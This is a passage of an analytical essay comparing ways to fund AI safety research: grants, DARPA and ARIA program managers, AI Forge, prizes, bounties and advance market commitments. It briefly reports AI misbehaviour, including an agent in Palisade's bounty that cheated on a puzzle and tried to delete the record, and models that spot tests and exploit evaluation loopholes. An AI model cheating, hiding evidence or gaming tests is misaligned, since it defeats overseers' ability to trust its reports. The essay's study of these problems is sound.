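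These were mostly contracts with large defense firms, on programs the department could not easily abandon. Officials who could withhold money seldom withheld much, though this doesn't show that the contractors were idle. AI safety officials might do no better, since judging an interpretability tool is often harder than noticing that an aircraft is late.

Supporters of grants reply that researchers are disciplined more by the need for renewals, and for a reputation that will persuade other funders and future colleagues, than by a fee. Suppose a renewal is worth $300,000 more to a laboratory than its next best option. If slack work would cut the chance of renewal from 80% to 50%, slacking costs the laboratory $90,000 on average. But if the funder can barely tell slack work from a hard problem, the chance might fall only to 75%, for an average loss of $15,000.

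The threat of non-renewal also works only if the funder might otherwise renew. In February 2026, AISI said it would open a second Alignment Project round that summer. It now says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Coefficient Giving's funding is growing quickly, and it says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A team that disappoints one funder may soon find another, unless funders share what they learn.

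The supporters' two arguments also conflict when a grant comes up for renewal. Reviewing results every year may keep researchers busy, but it recreates the short contracts that make exploration unattractive in Manso's model. To ease the conflict, a funder can check after a year whether the team hired people, ran the experiments and reported the failures honestly. It can then wait until the third or fifth year to judge whether the work succeeded, and make the reward for success large. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is somewhat similar. It provides $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave the group over the previous four. Waiting that long is expensive if the project was hopeless from the first year, so some funders prefer a manager who can stop it midway.

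## The case for active program managers

A funder that can stop a project midway needs less confidence at the start. Under a fixed price, buyer and supplier both have to estimate the whole job, and a five-year grant requires a lot of trust in the team. A program manager who can stop, redirect or enlarge projects only has to believe that the next stage is worth its cost. That suits research whose difficulty becomes clear only as people do it.

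The usual model is DARPA, which the US Defense Department set up in 1958. The US Energy Department has its own version, ARPA-E, and the UK Parliament created ARIA based partly on DARPA.

### How the DARPA method works

DARPA builds its programs around individual managers, whom it recruits from universities, companies and government laboratories, usually for three to five years. Because their terms are limited, these managers have a reason to move quickly and less reason than career officials to continue a failing program.

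The manager then writes down the problem. DARPA still uses a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. They cover what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what it will cost, and which midterm and final "exams" would show that it had worked. In AI safety, a final exam might require a tool to find 90% of the deceptive behaviors testers planted in unfamiliar models, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest answers. Such an exam sets the goal but leaves the method to the researchers, so the manager needs less foresight than a buyer who has to specify the work.

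Next, the manager funds several teams with rival approaches. Suppose four teams propose different ways to build the tool, each with an independent 25% chance of working, and full development costs $5 million per team. The manager pays each team $1 million for a first stage that shows whether its approach works, then pays $4 million more to finish one that does. At least one approach works 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), so the expected cost is $4 million + 0.68 × $4 million, or about $6.7 million. Funding all four teams to the end would cost $20 million for the same chance of success.

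Trying the approaches one at a time would be cheaper still, at about $5.5 million on average, because the manager could stop after the first success. But if each first stage takes six months, the manager might need two years to learn that none of the approaches works, compared with six months if the teams work in parallel. Working in parallel costs roughly $1.2 million more but saves time, which is worth more in AI than in most fields.

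The example favors the method by assuming that the teams succeed or fail independently. Four teams that share a false assumption about how models represent deception will fail together. If the teams always succeed or fail together, the manager pays $5 million on average for a 25% chance of success, when a single team would have offered the same chance for $2 million. The manager therefore has to pick approaches that would fail for different reasons, which takes technical judgment.

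Each stage ends with a go/no-go decision, in which the manager compares the results with the targets and decides which teams continue. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* lists the money available and the program's goals, as well as technical metrics, among the grounds for these decisions. A team can therefore meet every target and still be dropped because a rival did better or the agency's priorities changed. The manager can spend the money saved by dropping a team on a promising team, a newcomer or a problem that the first stage uncovered.

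### Putting the stages into an agreement

A manager's freedom to stop a project depends on the agreement the agency has signed. DARPA often uses other transactions, the flexible US agreements described earlier. Anyone requesting one must list the milestones, with a description, completion criteria, a due date and a payment for each. The milestones should relate directly to the program's technical metrics. A laboratory might earn $300,000 in month four for a set of test models and $700,000 in month ten for a tool that finds most of the flaws planted in those models.

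An agreement like this can look like a string of small fixed-price contracts, and DARPA does offer a fixed-price version. The difference is that DARPA can award the later phases separately or hold them as options, so a poor estimate of the third phase doesn't commit it to paying for that phase.

Public buyers in the EU can run a similar contest called *pre-commercial procurement*, which the European Commission set out in 2007. Several firms design solutions. The buyer pays the firms with the better designs to build prototypes, then pays those with the best prototypes to produce and test a small first batch. The firms keep the intellectual property and the buyer gets the right to use the results. This division of rights should lower the price. The Commission favors keeping at least two firms until the last phase. A buyer that wants commercial quantities afterwards holds a separate competition.

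The last rule is nearly the opposite of the US rule for prototypes, which can let the winning team skip a second competition. The European rule gives a firm less reason to take on a hard problem, since the firm may do the research and lose the sale, but it also leaves the buyer less exposed to hold-up. For a tool that several safety institutes would depend on for years, a second working supplier could easily be worth the cost of one more prototype.

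DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative adds government testing to staged funding. It aims to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose output is worth more than the computer costs. Nobody knows, and the companies that say they can have a financial interest in being believed, because they are selling shares. In Stage A, a company gets up to $1 million and about six months to describe a credible design. Stage B offers up to $15 million for a year's work on a detailed development plan and its risks. In Stage C, worth up to $300 million, government experts test whether the hardware can do what the company says.

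Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in 2025, and by the end of that year DARPA had moved about a dozen to Stage B. It judges each company against the goal instead of ranking them, so any number can pass. A buyer of alignment research could copy the rising payments quite easily. The testing would be harder to copy, because physicists broadly agree on what a working quantum computer should do, while alignment researchers still dispute how to measure how good an explanation of a model is.

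### Safeguarded AI

Circumstances changed between two stages of Safeguarded AI, ARIA's largest AI safety program, which has a budget of £59 million. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check other AI agents' plans against a mathematical model of the world and a written definition of safety, and produce evidence that a plan met that definition. David Dalrymple, the program director, divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications.

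ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single nonprofit for the machine learning part. It added a cheap first stage before that award. *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), published in August 2024, promised a call later that year for groups that would spend about four months developing full proposals. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), came in April 2025. It offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people for three and a half months, and warned that ARIA might fund nobody in the second stage.

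The teams had to plan an organization as well as a research program. ARIA thought the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it wanted strong security, an independent board and a legal structure that would keep profit from taking priority over the mission. It did not let for-profit companies or universities host the work directly, though either could set up an affiliated nonprofit.

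ARIA required applicants to propose their own metrics for each technical objective, measure how well existing tools already scored, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The predictions addressed the risk that eventually ended the award, which was that ordinary commercial models would reach the same scores anyway and the £18 million would buy very little.

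The second call opened on June 25, 2025, with a deadline of October 1. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the text of that call, confirms that a handful of teams had received first-stage funding. Applications had to be 30 to 50 pages long and include evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. ARIA also hoped for letters from people who had agreed to join. The winner would work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

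ARIA never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on November 28, 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help. Close to the deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably select no team. Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

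In the earlier formula, the chance that the need would persist had fallen. ARIA had spent at most about £1 million on the first stage, under 6% of the planned award, and could still use the £18 million elsewhere. If it had signed a two-year agreement for the whole job in the spring, it would have had to negotiate an exit or pay for work it no longer wanted.

The first stage deserves only part of the credit. Dalrymple changed his mind because of information from commercial models and METR's tests, which he would have had without paying anyone to write a proposal. The £1 million mattered mainly because ARIA had not yet committed the rest of the money. Staging also delayed the main work, which would have begun about 16 months after the August 2024 notice. A faster research agency might have had useful results before commercial models caught up.

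Nobody can rerun the program to see whether the decision was right, but the prediction about capabilities has held up reasonably well. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which one commercial model rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But the award was also meant to create a secure nonprofit with unusually strong governance, and better commercial models don't provide such an institution. Ammann says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to the tools part of the program instead.

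ARIA's second cancellation was a further round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and medical supply chains. It had planned the round on the theory that developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market and offer it only through safe channels. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, states that progress in AI had disproved this theory, so ARIA turned to cybersecurity instead. It let the existing application projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before its launch, took over as director.

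The program now buys in much smaller steps. ARIA takes proposals at any time for security software with machine-checked proofs, and reviews them every quarter. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each system they build. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* warns applicants that a quarterly review may produce no awards. Eight weeks is a sensible interval for software that an attacker can test, but it would be too short for the program's mathematical theory, where a team may have nothing to show for a year.

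### AI Forge

AI Forge, the US government's largest new attempt to apply the method to AI safety, reached its first call for proposals in the summer of 2026. It is a joint program of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with CAISSI as a close partner. DARPA's June 1 announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), names Matthew Marge as program manager and lists interpretability, control and resistance to attack as the research areas. Control here means techniques that keep an AI system within its operators' intentions.

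The problems came from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, presents each problem as a question. One is how to find the root cause when a system fails only after a long series of interactions and investigators cannot see inside the model. The interpretability questions have no numerical targets, so this part of the program lacks the exams that Heilmeier wanted. Teams will have to argue for their own tests, and officials will have more discretion in judging the teams.

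*About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's platform, describes the selection process. A university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside Research, the nonprofit administrator, passes the abstracts to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

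This is a weaker version of the DARPA method. A council makes the choices that a DARPA manager would traditionally make with the agency's approval, and the published process has no go/no-go decision between the award and the final demonstration. The program can still change direction, but mostly by choosing different problems for the next round. DARPA plans to revisit the challenges every six months, so by the time a 12-month project ends, its original challenge may have been revised twice.

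The first revision was substantial. The June report had 15 challenges in three areas. For Cycle 2, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine in four areas, including a new one, AI assurance. Control of automated research is now a separate challenge, and checking scientific results that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. A university that missed the first cycle can revise its idea and try again if it still fits.

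DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request for information, initially described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Computing does not count toward the cap, and GovSignals gives no fixed ceiling for it, so a project that needs extensive model access could cost the government considerably more.

The list of permitted costs covers salaries, tuition, travel and overhead, much like the budget of a cost-reimbursement grant. But the published terms leave the form of payment to the subcontract negotiations. Riverside Research could reimburse costs as they arise or pay fixed amounts at milestones. Under milestone payments, a university would have to cover the salaries itself if an experiment ran late.

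Demand is clearly strong, as DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In August the platform listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so it is too early to judge AI Forge's research. The program's design favors laboratories that can start immediately. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection, and a professor who has to recruit a postdoctoral researcher after the award could lose a third of the year. The results should spread quickly because teams are expected to release them under permissive open-source licenses. Open licensing also makes it harder for a team to demand better terms from agencies that come to rely on its work.

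### What studies of managers' discretion found

At ARPA-E, outside experts score the proposals, but program directors do not have to follow the scores when they choose among them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with the proposals that had the highest average scores. The directors leaned toward proposals on which the experts disagreed, especially when at least one expert rated the proposal highly.

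Supporters of active managers would welcome the directors' preference for proposals that divide reviewers. An idea that excites one reviewer and annoys two tends to lose when proposals are ranked by average score, and alignment research has many such ideas. But the preference shows only that directors choose a different portfolio from a committee's, not whether that portfolio is better.

*Public Contracting for Private Innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019) comes closer to measuring results. It compares two ways federal agencies fund research at companies, grants and cooperative agreements, the second of which involves officials more closely. Agencies used cooperative agreements more for early-stage work, and more where government scientists nearby had the relevant expertise. Projects under cooperative agreements produced more patents, even after the researchers adjusted for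 how agencies chose the type of agreement. That adjustment depends on its assumptions, and patents are a weak measure of safety research, much of which is published for anyone to use. The finding about expertise is probably more useful to a safety funder, because an official who cannot follow the research gains little from the right to redirect it.

Other evidence bears on who should define the problem. The US Air Force at first asked small businesses only for particular technologies, then also began inviting them to propose anything it might find useful. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell et al., 2021) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them should come mostly from the award. Winning an open competition made firms more likely to attract venture capital, win later military contracts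 outside the small-business program and obtain patents, while winning a competition for a particular technology had no such effects.

That is evidence against managers who specify the technology, but weaker evidence against the DARPA method, which specifies a goal. A goal can still be too narrow. The first Safeguarded AI plan assumed that the world would need specially trained gatekeepers, and an open call might have attracted someone who doubted that. But open calls may work less well for AI safety than for the Air Force, because many of the Air Force's firms had products with civilian buyers. A team that studies deception in AI models may have no customer except the funder, so an open call could bring in attractive companies and little safety research.

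### Favoritism, turnover and sudden stops

A manager who can overrule reviewers can also favor friends. ARIA requires program directors and reviewers to withdraw from decisions in which they have a real or apparent conflict of interest. Directors also take advice from outside experts and must justify their selections internally. These rules guard against a director funding a former business partner, but they do little to prevent favoritism toward research that fits the director's own views. Dalrymple had spent five years developing the vision behind Safeguarded AI, and a researcher who thought mathematical guarantees were a dead end had no reason to apply. Supporters reply that an agency should have many managers with different convictions. ARIA had 15 programs by March 2026, but a researcher whose alignment ideas do not fit Safeguarded AI has to look to other funders.

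Turnover brings fresh judgment, but it can also leave a program with a manager who doesn't believe in it. Safeguarded AI changed directors smoothly, with no changes to the contracts for its tools, and it helped that the new director, Ammann, already knew the teams and the mathematics. An agency can't count on having such a successor. Alignment research that needs ten years would outlast two or three DARPA managers, each of whom could end it.

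Sudden stops hurt junior researchers most. A professor can write another proposal, but a doctoral student in the third year of a project may have to start again. DARPA therefore may keep funding students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters if an other transaction agreement with a university ends early. The university must first try to find them other work and document the attempt, and the students must say what they will do with the time. ARIA's decision to let its application projects finish served a similar purpose. Applicants for the £18 million had less protection. Only the first-stage teams were funded to prepare their bids, so anyone else who had lined up staff and outside funding by September had done so at their own expense.

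As in Manso's model, the threat of being stopped also pushes researchers toward methods they already know. A good manager can reduce this effect by ending an approach while keeping the team, or by basing the first go/no-go decision on whether the experiment gave a clear answer, even if it was disappointing. This works only if researchers expect the manager to do it, and a manager on a three-year term has little time to earn that trust.

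Outsiders find it hard to check any of this. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so the public depends largely on what the agency volunteers. ARIA disclosed a good deal about the cancelled award, including who suggested stopping, but it has been less forthcoming elsewhere. Of the 22 theory teams listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, seven were labelled "closed" in August 2026, with no indication of whether they had finished, failed or lost a go/no-go decision. Other funders could learn a lot from those seven, since documenting any dead ends would save them from paying for the same work again.

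ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, defends the freedom to stop projects as good stewardship of public money. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), he says the board's job is to protect the agency's willingness to take risks while examining how and why it spends. The method takes a lot of staff attention. According to the same report, ARIA had 86 employees in March 2026, besides its contractors, and was supporting more than 200 research teams. Each team needs someone who understands its work well enough to tell a hard problem from a hopeless one. A funder that cannot hire such people may prefer to publish a test, promise a reward and let suppliers decide when to give up.

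## The case for paying only for results

A funder that pays only for results can buy research without judging how hard it is or choosing who should do it. The funder announces what it wants, how it will test the entries and what it will pay. Researchers enter only if they think they can do the work for less than the reward. A graduate student with an odd idea for catching deceptive models doesn't have to persuade a review panel or a program manager first. Crawford and Wulkan (2021) argue in *Federal Prize Competitions* that an agency can also set more ambitious goals this way, because the participants bear most of the risk of failure.

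US agencies spend very little on prizes for results. Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 federal competitions between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prize money, or roughly 0.02% of federal research spending over the period. Only 71 concerned AI. Crawford and Wulkan want more competitions, but as a supplement to steady funding for basic research, and they think competitions work best for early technologies whose performance the organizers can test.

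### Four ways to set the price

With a *prize*, the funder sets the amount before anyone knows what the work will cost. The funder can pay only if an entry meets a set standard, in which case it may owe nothing, or it can pay for the best entry received by the deadline, however poor.

A *bounty* is a payment for each accepted item, and any number of people can earn one. A funder might pay $5,000 for each new way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The total cost depends on how many ways are found, so the funder usually needs to cap it. People find the easy ones first, and the funder may have to raise the price to get the harder ones.

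An *advance market commitment* sets a price per unit and a maximum quantity for a product that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company could design a secure computing cluster for $40 million, then build each unit for $2 million. Once the design is finished, a government that wants 30 units can bargain the price down to $2.5 million, which leaves the company only $15 million to cover the design. A company that foresees this won't start. If the government promises beforehand to pay $4 million for each of the 30 units, a successful design earns the company $60 million above its production costs. Even with a 70% chance of success, the expected return is $42 million, which is more than the design costs. In return, the government can require the company to sell any further units at $2.5 million.

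This is the hold-up problem described earlier. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents the first formal model of how such a commitment solves it, and finds that the best terms depend heavily on how far along the product is in development.

*Milestone payments*, as in DARPA's agreements, go to a supplier the buyer has already chosen, and the two sides have to estimate the cost of each step to agree on the amounts. This loses much of the appeal of paying for results, because the buyer still has to pick a team and guess the difficulty.

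### How many should enter

More entrants make it likelier that somebody succeeds, but they also reduce each entrant's chance of being paid. Suppose a funder offers $5 million for a tool that meets a standard. Each entrant spends $400,000 and has an independent 20% chance of meeting it, and if several do, the funder draws lots. With *n* entrants, each can expect

$5 million × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / *n*

| Entrants | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected reward for each | Combined spending |
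|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1.00 million | $0.4 million |
| 4 | 59% | $0.74 million | $1.6 million |
| 8 | 83% | $0.52 million | $3.2 million |
| 11 | 91% | $0.42 million | $4.4 million |
| 12 | 93% | $0.39 million | $4.8 million |

Eleven teams will enter, because a twelfth would expect to lose money. If the tool is worth $10 million to society, that is three too many, because the last three together spend $1.2 million to raise the chance of success by eight percentage points, a gain worth about $0.8 million.

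The funder expects to pay out about $4.6 million, slightly more than all eleven teams spend. On average, it therefore still covers the cost of failed attempts, because the prize is large enough to make a probable loss worth risking. It pays nothing if every team fails.

The funder also can't ignore the difficulty altogether. If each team's chance of success is 10% instead of 20%, only five teams enter and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%. At 5%, even a lone entrant would expect to win only $250,000 on average after spending $400,000, so no team enters. A funder that underestimates the difficulty loses time but no money, and it can raise the prize and wait again. If the tool has to be ready before the next generation of models, though, losing that time may be worse than losing money.

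These numbers assume that every team works equally hard, which is unlikely in a crowded contest. In *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), Curtis Taylor modeled firms that decide how long to keep searching for a better result. Each additional rival makes a firm less likely to win, so it gives up sooner. Taylor found that a sponsor generally does better by limiting entry than by opening the contest to everyone. In *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003), Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale let contestants bid for the size of the prize as well as compete on quality. They showed that in a large class of contests the buyer should invite only two competitors. If one is much stronger, the buyer should handicap it so that the other keeps trying.

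A buyer who follows this advice has to know which two contestants to invite, and avoiding that choice was one of the reasons for offering a prize. The advice also works better when the contestants would attack the problem in similar ways. When nobody knows which approach might work, a twentieth entrant with a new idea could be worth more than extra effort from the first two.

Taylor's model offers a reason to use contests for alignment research in particular. If no court can tell whether a result is good enough, a buyer who promised to pay for a good one can take it and deny that it met the standard. A buyer who must give the prize to somebody gains nothing by understating the quality of the best entry, but must also pay when every entry is useless.

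### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for lower-income countries, launched it in 2009 with $1.5 billion from donors. Manufacturers received a subsidy on top of a base price that began at $3.50 a dose.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020 companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. An outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, recommends further checks on how robust the paper's estimates are.

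Few people dispute that the vaccines did a lot of good, but they disagree about how much of it would have happened anyway. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that coverage was three to four times that of two comparable vaccines over a similar period, but it also credits other programs and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. A second evaluation for Gavi concluded that the commitment had sped up the vaccine's use, though demand might have been high without it.

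The evidence that the commitment sped up research is much weaker. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the commitment existed (MSF Access Campaign, 2020). The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) reports that Pfizer and GSK were about to enter the market when the scheme started, and that they received most of the subsidy. The money did much more for the donors' other aims, such as getting vaccines to children.

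It was also slow to produce competition. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to join, won quality approval for its vaccine only in December 2019. The following June it agreed to supply doses at $2, 43% below the original price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Gavi's second evaluation attributes the weak competition before then to this late entry and the subsidy's design. It adds that demand forecasts were consistently too high, which reduced manufacturers' confidence in Gavi.

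A funder of AI safety would have more trouble with both. Gavi could at least count the children who needed a vaccine, whereas nobody knows how many laboratories and agencies would buy a deception detector. And a commitment that brought nearly finished vaccines to market is little evidence of whether a similar promise would produce a method nobody yet knows how to build.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

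DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is a better test of whether a prize can produce new technology. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA cut the field from 42 teams to seven and awarded each finalist $2 million from a total prize pool of $29.5 million (DARPA 2024). A year later, the top three teams won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

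The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the software for the final. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who studied the contest records and the finalists' code for *SoK*, count 25, of which the systems repaired 12. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which covers running the finished systems but not two years of development or the prizes.

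Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the problems were. Fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program automatically generated inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. An ordinary coding assistant repaired 33 of them when the researchers showed it how to trigger each flaw. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied just these basic methods would have finished in the top three.

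The finalists made real advances. Together they found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly thanks to language models. But the winner gained much of its lead in the later stages, after the second- and third-placed teams' systems had failed. DARPA wanted systems that could run unattended for days, so rewarding reliability made sense. A funder hoping for a new idea in alignment might be disappointed to have paid for good engineering.

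The tools have spread slowly since. The finalists released their code, but they had written it for large cloud systems with budgets of hundreds of dollars per problem, so ordinary developers could not easily run it. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software, with up to $10,000 per project. By the time that phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

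Operators of critical infrastructure have been harder to win over. Theori, the third-placed team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Trail of Bits, which came second, had to build a new system to analyze the software inside medical devices. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, now hosts two projects that grew out of the contest and has accepted a third.

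The winning system from DARPA's earlier contest of the same kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, was easier to put into use because the Defense Department became a customer. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes. Crawford and Wulkan report that after the 2016 final, the Defense Department gave the winning team an $8 million contract to turn its system into a product, followed by $45 million to deploy it. A funder comparing a prize with a research contract should also budget for developing and deploying the winning system.

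### Bounties for tests and for bad behavior

AI safety bounties have been much smaller. In late 2024, AISI offered one for new tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design. AISI offered those who reached the second stage £2,000 for computing costs but promised the full bounty only for a finished test that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 per successful test.

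This arrangement is unusual because the hours worked determine the price, but AISI pays only if it accepts the result. It avoids underpaying for a hard test. But a developer who expects a 50% chance of acceptance should treat £150 an hour as £75, which may not attract a specialist with other work.

AISI could specify much of what it wanted from a test. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires that a computer can score the test without human graders, and that a leading model or a person has completed at least one sample. It also recommends that developers consult an expert in the field and make the test hard enough to stay useful for 12 to 24 months. An AISI reviewer then checks the submission, and AISI takes over maintenance. The mandatory items are the ones that are easy to check, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a test captures a real danger.

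AISI does not appear to have published how many submissions it accepted or how many of the resulting tests it has used on a model, so outsiders can't calculate what a useful test cost. One clue is a £2.3 million contract with a firm, Smarter Society, to administer AISI's fund for outside evaluations. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's database of contracts, it ran from October 21, 2024 to March 31, 2025, which closely matches the bounty's schedule. The entry doesn't separate the firm's own costs from any money it passed on to developers. If all of it had gone to developers at £15,000 a task, the contract would have paid for about 150 tests.

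A bounty can also buy evidence of failure. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, offered $250 to $1,000 for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that Palisade received 295 submissions and paid $3,750 in total for nine of them, less than $13 per submission received. In the top entry, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it, then tried to delete the file recording that it had cheated.

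That was cheap, and Palisade also published the submissions it didn't pay for, so other researchers can use them. But the judging criteria included "viral potential", which favors striking failures over common ones. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could also adjust a scenario until the agent misbehaved. The collection therefore shows that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do.

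In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for proposals on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has, even when a false answer would look better to the people checking it. The center paid dozens of entrants for proposals it considered promising, although none solved the problem. It judged proposals largely by trying to imagine cases in which each would fail, so entrants won by persuading expert readers, much as grant applicants do.

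### Capital, secrecy and bad targets

Critics object that paying only for results shuts out teams without capital. In the $5 million example, each of the eleven teams makes a small profit on average but loses its $400,000 about eleven times out of twelve. A large company can afford to enter many such contests, but a nonprofit with six months of savings can't afford even one. Advance market commitments are even harder on small teams, because the money arrives only as the product sells. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, see strong promise in these commitments but conclude that funders need to complement them.

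The usual remedy is to pay promising teams along the way. DARPA gave each finalist in the Cyber Grand Challenge $750,000 to build its system. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the $2 million semifinal awards funded the next year's work (Trail of Bits, 2025). For the final, DARPA also gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

Staging the prize works, but it means the sponsor no longer pays only for final results. The finalists won $22.5 million in the two rounds, $14 million of it before the final, and four of the seven won nothing more. A staged prize is much like a program manager's go/no-go decision, except that who continues depends on a published scoring rule. If the rule is good, this helps outsiders who distrust the manager's judgment.

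Another complaint is that contestants hide their methods from each other. Seven teams working in secret may all try the same failed approach, and the losers have little reason to write it up afterward. DARPA partly addressed this by requiring teams to release their systems to receive prize money. That helps at the end of a contest but not during it, when an alignment researcher might learn most from a rival's failed experiment. A funder could pay smaller sums at each stage for well-documented failures, but it would then need someone to judge which failures were worth documenting.

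The most serious objection to paying only for results in AI safety is that a team can meet a badly specified target without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues found this even in computer security, where the tests are unusually good. The coding assistant produced 53 repairs for the planted flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of those were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the flaw in place. The winning finalist's repairs were correct 84% of the time, compared with 32% for the third-placed team. The scoring rules penalized errors so lightly that a team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score.

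An alignment prize would face a further difficulty, because the model being tested may respond to the test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A prize for the training method that most reduces a model's measured deception could therefore go to a method that taught the model to recognize when it was being tested.

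Paying in stages lets the funder improve a poor test before it has spent most of the money. In the semifinal, DARPA accepted a repair only if the same team had proved that the flaw existed, which hurt teams that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them. For the final, the organizers checked each repair against the evidence from every team. They also ran three unscored rounds, in which they and the contestants found mistakes. The later payments for work on real software corrected another weakness, since planted flaws can differ from the ones programmers make by accident. None of this would help a funder that can't recognize a wrong answer.

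### Advance commitments for AI safety

Proposals for an advance market commitment in AI safety are still at an early stage. A Federation of American Scientists memo suggests one for interpretability but does not define the product. It also suggests "buyer-of-first-resort" arrangements, in which agencies would agree to be the first customers for interpretability software. A comment on the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering a commitment for "AI safety credits" but does not explain what a credit would be.

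In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes quick grants for fundamental research and advance commitments only where clear technical milestones are achievable. His example for advance commitments is a secure computing environment for training large AI models. A funder could plausibly write a standard for that, such as requiring that a skilled team with $5 million and six months fail to steal the model. The funder could also count the likely customers, since few organizations train models that large.

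Kraprayoon doesn't propose a price, a quantity or a standard, so a government would still have to write most of the contract. It would also have to decide what happens if attackers learn a new technique after the first ten units have passed. Interpretability still lacks metrics, so a funder would probably have to pay for developing them by some other means first.

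## The case for building the capability in a public or standing institution

Someone has to develop metrics for interpretability before a funder can write them into a contract, and a government can employ the people who do it. Supporters of this approach argue that a buyer shouldn't contract for separate pieces of work that it can't yet specify. For example, an agency might ask whether a new model helps novices make a pathogen, then learn a month later that the model may be hiding its abilities from testers. The agency's own researchers could change course the same day, while a contractor would need an amended contract and probably more money.

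A standing team is flexible, but the agency pays for it even when there is little to do. Suppose the team costs $8 million a year, while contractors charge $700,000 for each question, including the cost of agreeing on terms. The team is cheaper only if the agency has at least 12 questions a year. With eight, the agency would save $2.4 million by using contractors, provided their answers were just as good.

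### What a contractor can cut

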